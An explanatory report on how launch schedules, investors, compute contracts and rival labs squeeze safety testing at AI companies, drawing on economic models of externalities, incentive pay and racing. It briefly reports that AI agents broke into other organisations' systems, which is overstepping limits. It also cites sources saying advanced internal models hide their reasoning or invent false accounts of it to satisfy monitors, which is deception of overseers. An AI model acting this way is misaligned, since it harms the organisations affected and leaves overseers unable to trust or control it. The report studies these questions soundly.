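# How pressure to move faster shapes safety testing in AI labs

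## What does it mean to hurry a safety test?

Companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before deploying them. A safety test is a planned trial of a model, or of its safeguards. Testers might ask the model for help with a biological weapon, give it a practice computer network to break into, or watch whether it hides its actions from the people in charge of it. Named people then consider the results when they make the release decision, which is whether the company may deploy the model.

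The testing window is the time between testers getting a model and the decision that depends on their results. Testers have to hurry when the window is shorter than their work needs, usually because of schedule pressure, which is a demand to finish sooner than planned or to keep a date after the work has fallen behind. A retest is a test run after an earlier one failed, usually after a fix. Retests are under the most pressure because part of the window has already passed before they can begin.

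### From training to release

Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make them. The work starts with pretraining, in which software adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well. A pretrained model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so engineers train it further. They give it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and staff start using a promising version for their own work. The version the company plans to release, together with its safeguards, is the launch candidate.

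OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these steps into three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model inside sealed computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which outsiders get access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so testing is not all left to the end. More capable models need safeguards earlier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, a model with "High" ability in a field such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" ability needs them during development.

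OpenAI has since been moving its checks earlier, into training. In July 2026 its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By August OpenAI was preparing a new version of the rulebook, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described the full form of this documentation, a "safety case" of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as something the company was still building towards.

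Some tests, however, cannot start early. Nobody can test a filter before it exists, and a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because more training can change what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists such a change among the possible reasons for revising a model's published risk assessment. The tests most relevant to the release decision therefore have to wait for the launch candidate, which the engineers finish last.

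### Who tests, and who decides

The developer's own staff run the core tests. At OpenAI, a team called Preparedness ran them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed the team's work to senior staff in other teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputed the report. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each area of risk all answered to the company's head of safety.

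Testing before deployment begins with automated tests that staff can run in bulk on every new model. If the scores suggest that a model may have reached a new level of danger, OpenAI also weighs slower evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts and what it calls "resource-intensive third party evaluations". These third parties, or external evaluators, are outside organisations that test a developer's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three jobs for them. Some run their own tests on early checkpoints, and in certain fields they test both with and without safeguards. Others review OpenAI's methods, and subject specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field. This external work supplements OpenAI's in-house tests.

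ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes more recent agreements under which the research organisation METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Some outside scrutiny will therefore happen before there is a launch candidate, but the launch candidate will still need testing.

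Other people decide whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, that reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then advises senior management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and management can accept or reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees major releases. It can delay a release until the company has resolved any safety concerns, OpenAI (2025) told governments in an update on its voluntary commitments. In its November 2026 account, the company says only that determinations at each stage "may" go to the advisory group for review.

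Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a shorter decision chain. In-house experts draft a risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The two executives need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway. At both companies, the people who judge the test results also run the business that is waiting to launch the model.

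### A date moved and a date kept

Executives can shorten a test by moving the launch earlier, perhaps because a rival is about to release something. They can also shorten it by keeping the launch date when training runs late.

When safety testing comes last, testers have from the day the launch candidate is ready until the day of the release decision. Moving the launch earlier and delivering the model late both shorten that period, by a day for every day of change. Slack, meaning spare time in the schedule that can absorb a delay without moving the final date, would reduce the loss. Without slack, the testers bear all of it, even when the engineers caused the delay by taking extra time.

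The two forms probably feel different inside the company. When a launch is moved earlier, somebody makes that decision on a particular day, and the head of testing can object to it. When training finishes late and the launch date stays the same, nobody has to decide anything. An objection then sounds like a request for a delay, although the testers are asking only for the time they were originally given.

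A company can also delay the launch. OpenAI says that its newer safety requirements slow its releases, and that it held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Testing loses time only when a company is more willing to change the testing plan than the launch date.

### A ten-week plan with one week of testing

Suppose a company allows six weeks for the last round of training and four for testing, with the launch at the end of week 10. Management moves the launch two weeks earlier, and then training overruns by a week.

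| | Training ends | Launch | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | end of week 6 | end of week 10 | 4 weeks |
| Launch brought forward by 2 weeks | end of week 6 | end of week 8 | 2 weeks |
| Training also overruns by 1 week | end of week 7 | end of week 8 | 1 week |

The project has lost a fifth of its time overall, but training has grown by a sixth and testing has shrunk by three quarters. Nobody in the story chose to cut testing that much. The managers who moved the launch could tell themselves that two weeks of testing remained, and whoever let training overrun took only one more week from testing.

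Testing begins, and at the end of day 4 the model fails a test by giving detailed help with an attack that its safeguards should have blocked. The original plan would have left 24 days at this point, but now three jobs have to fit into three days.

The testers must first reproduce the failure and work out whether the fault lies in the model, in a filter around it or in the test. Engineers then have to fix it by training the model further, changing the filter or withdrawing the feature that caused it. The testers must then retest, and even if diagnosis and repair took no time, three days would not be enough to repeat the four days of testing already done. Repeating them may well be necessary, because further training produces a new model, and the tests passed on days 1 to 3 were run on the old one. The people who make the release decision also need some hours to read the results.

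The company can postpone the launch, release the model without the faulty feature, or find a quicker way to retest.

### Ways to save time on a retest

Six shortcuts are open to the team, and it can combine them.

- **Fewer trials.** A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may bring nine refusals and then a dangerous answer. A team that planned a thousand attempts and makes fifty can easily miss a fault that shows itself rarely.
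- **Only the failed item.** The team reruns the test that failed and carries over every other result. That is safe if the repair touched nothing else, which is the very thing the omitted tests would have checked.
- **The same questions.** Writing new test questions takes expert time. But engineers who have studied the failed questions can end up fixing the model's answers to those questions while the underlying weakness remains, much as a pupil who resits an identical exam may have learned only the answers.
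- **An earlier version.** If the repaired model is not ready, testers can start on a checkpoint. Testing checkpoints is good practice when it comes on top of the final tests: before the launch of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers worked for several months on snapshots from different stages of training. It becomes a shortcut when the snapshot's result stands in for the launch candidate's.
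- **No outside check.** External evaluators need secure access, information and time. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the exchange took several weeks. It also led OpenAI to change the tests, so a company that skips this step may lose a real correction along with the delay.
- **Explaining the failure away.** The team concludes that the test was faulty, the request unrealistic or the harm minor, and runs nothing. Sometimes the team is right, since bad tests exist, and OpenAI openly counts the soundness of a test's method when it judges the result. The warning sign is uneven scrutiny, where staff pick apart a failure and let a pass from the same test go through unexamined.

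Each of these shortcuts makes a false pass more likely, where a model passes but still has the fault the test was meant to find. For the first shortcut, how much more likely depends on how rare the fault is and how many trials the team runs. Outsiders may not see any difference, because they learn of the tests mainly from the system card. This is the developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, which OpenAI publishes at launch. A card could truthfully state that the model failed a test, that engineers fixed the fault and that the model then passed, whether the retest used a thousand new questions or twenty old ones.

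### When a short test is enough

A short test can still be a good one. A program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight and score the answers, which would take a team of people weeks. When OpenAI rewrote its rulebook in 2025, it cited faster releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests still measure the right thing. This is reasonable as long as the deeper dives take place.

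Another good reason to test less is that a model has changed only slightly. A developer that has altered only the tone of a chatbot's answers gains little from repeating a long study of biological weapons. OpenAI allows itself "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model. Anthropic publishes its full risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, and adds a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. This reasoning holds only if the change really is small, and the developer decides whether it is. One of OpenAI's exemptions depends more on timing than on the model. In its six-monthly reviews, the company will not consider it necessary to update a model's published risk assessment if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

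A test's length alone is a poor guide to whether it was hurried, because two days are enough if experts designed the test to take two days, while a week is too short if they designed it to take four weeks. Even a well-designed short test is better at finding dangerous abilities than at ruling them out, so OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. After a failure, it is also harder to justify less testing on the grounds that the change was small. Testers need evidence that the repair removed the known fault, however few lines of code or hours of training it took.

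## Who presses AI labs to move faster, and how does the pressure reach the testers?

Executives choose the launch date, and testers get whatever time that leaves them. Investors and rivals both give executives reasons to choose an early date, and company filings and executives' statements make those reasons fairly clear. Much less is public about what happens inside a company when testing isn't finished in time for an early launch. The evidence for that is some testimony from staff and a good deal of inference.

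### What shareholders are paying for

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) on the Nasdaq stock exchange at $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, but the price soon fell and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Anyone who bought at the opening price and held had lost more than a quarter of their money within four trading days.

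The fall came during a wider sell-off in technology shares, amid worry about high AI valuations and the cost of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Facebook's shares also dropped below their issue price on their second day of trading, in 2012, so an early fall is a poor guide to a company's future. The growth investors expect matters more for testing than the fall itself. Even on the day of the fall, the market valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months. Shareholders were paying mostly for future growth, and quarterly growth had already slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

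Ordinary shareholders cannot simply order Anthropic to move faster. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for going public, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

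A low share price could still trouble the founders, because it makes raising more money more expensive and reduces the wealth of employees who hold shares. This is the most likely way for the stock market to affect the launch schedule, but it is an inference. There is no public evidence that Anthropic shortened a test because its shares fell.

OpenAI is still a private company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. It has filed confidentially for an IPO but does not plan to list before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

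OpenAI's investors have shown that they can influence who runs the company. In late 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a dispute that appeared to involve safety. He returned five days later, after pressure from employees and investors (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). The episode does not show whether any investor has ever asked for a shorter safety test.

### Computing power ordered years ahead

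AI companies also have to pay for computing power that they ordered long before they needed it. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts the total of Anthropic's contracts for computing and other infrastructure at as much as $807 billion. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but according to Yeni Şafak, it must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business.

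The terms vary. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI arm will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. From 2027, Anthropic can leave a SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. Its contract with Amazon, worth at least $110 billion, runs until 2036.

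Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year. That is more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of spring 2026, so the company has to grow quickly just to pay the bills it has already agreed to. Its customers mostly pay by usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. OpenAI has made a similar bet. By December 2025 it had committed $1.4 trillion to cloud computing and was forecasting a $74 billion operating loss for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

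Rented machines probably do not stand idle while testers repeat a test. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so machines that are not running a new model can run an old one. The company also had about $132 billion in cash and easily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, plenty to survive a launch delay of a few weeks. The contracts put pressure on the schedule more gradually, by committing the company to years of fast growth that it cannot get from its existing models alone.

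### Rivals and the short life of a model

Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. None of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has held the lead among paid models for long. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that free, downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Prices are also falling. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

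Suppose a model has 26 weeks on the market before a newer one replaces it. A two-week retest takes up about 8% of that time, and a four-week retest about 15%. If the company's next model slips by the same amount, the company receives most of the revenue later and loses little of it. But a rival's launch will not slip to match, and customers may switch to the rival while they wait. Delay is therefore most expensive when a competitor is about to release something, which is also when executives are most likely to want an earlier date.

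Competition also gives executives an argument against slowing down alone. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise to pause development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts.

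Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people at the meeting cited in The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The companies fear that a joint slowdown might break competition law. These statements are all about the overall pace of development. A company could refuse to slow down alone and still give its testers enough time on each model, if it planned for that time and kept to the plan.

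### Two releases that OpenAI may have hurried

Altman gave the clearest public evidence that a rival's success can lead to earlier launches. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with R1, a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nolan reports that on 27 January Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would move up some releases in response.

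This is strong evidence that a rival can change OpenAI's schedule, because the chief executive said so publicly at the time. It is much weaker evidence about testing. Nolan does not name the models Altman meant or say how many days OpenAI saved. An earlier launch would have reduced testing time only if testers had not yet finished with a model and nobody found the time elsewhere, and Altman's statement does not show whether that happened.

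In the second case, in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI shortly after Google released Gemini 3, which impressed many users. In internal memos described by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalized. Teams would join daily calls, and managers encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to this work. To make room, OpenAI paused other projects, including advertising, shopping tools and health agents.

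Reporters wrote that month that OpenAI had also hastened GPT-5.2, its next model, because of Gemini 3. As Asianet Newsable describes them, the memos contain no launch date for GPT-5.2 and no dispute with staff who wanted more time, so the allegation that executives overruled such staff should be treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, safety testing was not necessarily shortened, because the staff may have wanted a few more weeks to improve the model, as engineers often do.

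The memos are more informative about how a company can speed up. OpenAI made room for the urgent work by delaying other products, which did not necessarily take any time from testers. Moving staff between teams is more worrying, because a test team that lends people to a product can do less testing even if it has the same amount of time. It is not publicly known whether any testers moved during the code red.

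### From the launch date to the test team

An announced release date is the simplest way for pressure to reach testers. Once an executive has told customers when a model will arrive, a tester who asks for another week is also asking the company to explain the delay publicly. A promise as vague as Altman's in January 2025 is easier to adjust, but everyone in the company can still infer from it which direction the dates should move.

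Employees who own shares have a financial interest in a launch. Anthropic allowed certain employees and other insiders to sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and it tied later sales to its earnings announcements. Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks handling the company's public offering, The Straits Times reports. Anyone who can sell after the next earnings announcement gains if a successful launch raises the share price before then. That includes testers who own shares, and they could lose money if a retest delays the launch. A bonus for launching on time would have an even stronger effect, because it would depend only on the date.

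People do not always follow these incentives. There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic judged a test more leniently because of their shares, or that the company pays bonuses of this kind. Many employees are wealthy enough, or worried enough about AI, that a short delay might not matter to them.

An AI company can run short of computing time even after booking enormous amounts of it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses a single pool of machines for training, research and customers, and does not disclose how it divides them. A retest with thousands of trials presumably has to draw on the same pool, quite possibly while engineers are training the next model. If the testers cannot get enough machines, they may have to run fewer trials even though the launch date has not changed.

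Pressure can also affect the release decision after testing ends. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic tells investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a retest gives a borderline result. One manager might want another week of trials, while another might think the model has passed, and the second opinion is more convenient for anyone who is also responsible for sales. The schedule can influence the outcome without anyone breaking a rule or giving an improper order. This makes the influence hard to document, since the written record may contain only the reasons people gave for calling the result a pass.

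Testers can run short of time because research moves quickly, even without pressure from investors or launch dates. Anthropic's own models now contribute to its research, and the company warns in its prospectus that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly to leave enough time for this work. The warning shows that the company considers the problem plausible enough to disclose to investors, but not that it has already run out of time, since companies commonly list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

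### What staff have said

Jan Leike made one of the best-known complaints when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He had jointly led Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when it has competing goals. Leike added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time.

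Leike is a strong witness to those priorities because he gave his name, held a senior post and had argued with the people in charge. In the remarks Nolan quotes, however, he does not mention a particular test or a launch that left too little time for testing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. If he was right, the departures may have hurt testing without any change to launch dates, because a smaller team gets less done in the same time. It is unclear how many of those who left had worked on pre-launch tests.

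Steven Adler, who led safety research and programmes for new products during four years at OpenAI, announced his departure on the same day that Altman promised earlier releases. He called the race towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work, a "very risky gamble". In his view, even a lab that wants to behave responsibly has to worry that others will "cut corners to catch up". Theorists have also studied this problem with formal models of racing. Adler's former job gives weight to his opinion of the pressure on launches, but in his statement he was describing the whole industry and did not accuse OpenAI of cutting any specific test.

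By September 2026 such worries were more widespread, or at least more public. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", employees at several companies discussed how to raise the alarm. The Irish Times spoke to a dozen of them, and six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Like Adler, these employees objected mainly to the general speed of the work.

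The largest group of witnesses comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, which cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some researchers and employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

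The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the article as one unhappy employee's complaint. But the sources are anonymous, and readers cannot tell how many had seen test results or taken part in a release decision. Two dozen is the number of people who had doubts about releasing the models. Mills does not say how many people feared that executives would put profits first, and she does not report that two dozen people saw managers hurry a test. The companies had not yet released the models, so the fear about profits was about a decision executives had still to make.

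One technical problem in the article affects how much time testers need. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have been acting to satisfy the testers. Testers would probably want more varied tests and more time to study the answers, so a schedule that was long enough for an older model could be too short for a new one.

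Both companies replied to Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newer safety requirements and the delays they could cause. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", giving the example of a recent model whose pretraining Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Both spokespeople addressed the charge that executives care only about profit, but neither said how long the companies give their testers. Press reports of shortened tests for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are more direct evidence about testing time than any of this testimony.

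### Investors lose from accidents too

A shareholder who wants quick growth may also want careful testing. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes argues that a failure by an AI agent could cost investors money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security spending and slower launches. It could also make business customers trust Anthropic less. Anthropic has courted those customers by presenting itself as the careful company. Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could harm its business, because the public and regulators might turn against the whole industry.

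The companies have recently accepted some delays. Besides holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI has interrupted some training to meet its safety requirements, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic, which had only just listed its shares, delayed training its latest model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These decisions suggest that investors don't always get the earliest possible launch. The delays may even have served investors' interests, after AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems over the summer.

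Still, Anthropic has been careful about how much it promises to give up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that the prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is his interpretation of a document written to sell shares, and the later training delay is some evidence against it. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

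Customers can press a lab to move faster or to test more carefully. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. A bank that uses Claude might leave after a serious accident, or because a rival released a better model while Anthropic was still testing its own. The sales team will probably hear about the better model straight away, but it may never learn how many customers stayed because a retest prevented an accident.

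## Why would a company that wants safety still test too little?

Accidents are expensive for AI companies, so even a purely selfish one has a reason to test its models. Economists have several explanations of why that reason can be too weak, none of which requires anyone to be reckless or dishonest. Other people may bear most of the harm. The company may reward its staff for launching a model but not for testing it well. A rival may be about to launch first.

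### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a model has failed a test, engineers have repaired it, and a proper retest would take two weeks and cost the company $100 million. The retest would cut the chance of an accident that does $20 billion of harm by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $200 million to society (1% of $20 billion), twice the cost of the retest. But if the company would bear only a quarter of the harm, the reduction is worth just $50 million to the company, so it would lose money by running the retest.

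A company that considers only its own finances will run a retest if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability and by the share of the harm the company bears. In this example, the company would pay for any retest that costs less than $50 million, while society would want any that costs less than $200 million. The company would have to bear at least half the harm before it chose the $100 million retest. The gap may be wider still, because some of the $100 million is probably revenue that goes to a rival during the delay, which is a loss to the company but not to society.

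Caring about other people makes managers more willing to retest, but it may not be enough. The retest saves outsiders $150 million on average. If managers count each dollar of an outsider's loss as a third of a dollar of their own, that adds $50 million to the value of the retest, and the company just breaks even. If they count it as a fifth, the retest is worth only $80 million to them, which is less than it costs, so they skip it even though they sincerely care about safety.

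The argument applies most clearly when the people harmed are not the company's customers. Many of the people AI could harm are third parties, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Liability law is the obvious remedy. If courts made the company pay for all the harm, the retest would be worth the full $200 million to it. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the very worst accidents. If the company in the example could pay at most $5 billion, the retest would again be worth only $50 million to it. If the possible harm were ten times larger, at $200 billion, the retest would be worth $2 billion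 to society but still only $50 million to the company.

Customers and reputation can also make a company careful. In the standard economic account, which Askell and colleagues describe, buyers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has a reason to protect its reputation. This works well when buyers can judge safety, but buyers of AI mostly can't, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to find out if a failure could be catastrophic. A bank soon notices when a model gets its figures wrong, but it may never find out how carefully the developer checked whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Customers who pay for reliability therefore probably get more reliability testing, but not necessarily more testing for rare harms to other people.

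Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures. If they are right, law and institutions can narrow the gap between what a failure costs a company and what it costs society, and AI had fewer such laws and institutions in 2019.

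All these calculations assume managers know how much a retest would reduce the risk. If they believe it would cut the chance of an accident by 0.4 percentage points when the true figure is 1 point, they will value it at no more than $80 million. Even a company that had to pay for all the harm would then skip the retest.

### Rewards for launching

Managers who want good tests also have to get their staff to produce them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them well. In one of its examples, a school pays teachers according to their pupils' scores in basic skills. The teachers may then spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the exam does not cover. Some may also cheat, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her geography pupils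 answers to the state's basic-skills test to improve her own performance rating.

Everyone in an AI company can see whether a model launched on time. It is much harder to see how good a test was, because a good test and a poor one can both end in a pass, and the difference may become clear only months later, if at all.

The model uses a linear contract, in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. For two tasks it looks like this:

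pay = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

Here x₁ is measured progress towards the launch, x₂ is the measured quality of testing, and β is a fixed salary. The numbers α₁ and α₂ set the size of the bonus for each task. Each measurement equals what the worker achieved plus a random error.

The error matters because most people dislike risk in their pay. If a bonus depends on a noisy measurement, the employer has to pay extra to compensate for that risk. When the two tasks do not interfere with each other, the best bonus for a task is B / (1 + rcσ²), where B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the error. The bonus should therefore shrink as the measurement gets noisier, and it should be zero if nobody can measure the quality of testing at all.

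A bonus for shipping work reduces testing when the two tasks compete for the same hours. Suppose a tester on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and divide them as the company asks, say 25 on getting the model ready to ship and 15 on careful testing. Beyond 40 hours, work becomes steadily more tiresome, so the tester would need $10 to work the 41st hour, rising to $100 for the 50th. The company then offers $100 for each hour's worth of progress towards the launch. The tester now works 50 hours, but each hour of testing would cost $100 in lost bonus, so the tester spends all 50 on shipping. The company gets 25 more hours of shipping work but no careful testing.

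This result is extreme because every hour spent on one task is taken from the other and the tester responds only to money. But it explains why an employer might sensibly offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the idea to builders who renovate homes. If the householder cannot measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them, the best contract is a fixed payment with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind risk.

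When the tasks compete less directly, the employer has to subtract the value of the displaced work before setting the bonus. Suppose an extra hour of shipping work is worth $300 to the company but displaces 45 minutes of careful testing, which is worth $400 an hour. The gain and the loss are both $300, so the best bonus for shipping is zero, even though shipping is valuable and easy to measure. If the tasks help each other, a bonus for shipping could instead improve testing, for example if the same software made both jobs quicker.

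A company that understands all this can protect its testers by paying them a fixed salary or by giving shipping and testing to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, when an employer can divide work freely between two people, it is best to give one the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure tasks. The employer can then reward the first person strongly without drawing the second away from careful work. A company can also use rules instead of bonuses. If it forbids a launch until the testers have finished a planned retest, it does not need to pay them to resist the temptation to stop early.

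Employers seem to behave roughly as the theory suggests. Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90% of extra sales, but managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits. According to the theory, such a bonus might lead managers to neglect the long-term value of restaurants they don't own. This is evidence about how firms set pay, and only indirect evidence about how a bonus would affect a safety test.

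Assigning launches and safety testing to different people helps less at the top of a company, where the same executives are responsible for both the launch and its safety. Testers on a fixed salary can also still gain from a launch if they own shares in the company.

### A race between two teams

A company that would bear the whole cost of a disaster and has perfectly loyal staff might still test too little if it feared losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, based on a race to build the first truly powerful AI in which the winner gains an enormous advantage.

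Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a number μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down, as a two-week retest would.

The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

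In the simplest case, two teams compete, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose both choose the same safety level, s, so each has an even chance of winning. One of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because its own victory is worth s on average and the rival's is worth s(1 − e). The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost comes in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, because its AI is now slightly more dangerous. That cost is ε/2. The team keeps lowering its safety as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and stops when the two are equal:

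s = μ / 2e

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. But a team that chose complete safety alone would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125. The overall chance of disaster would fall only to about 44%, because the less careful team would usually win.

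### More rivals, more hostility and more information

For n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the formula becomes s = μ/en. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
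|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

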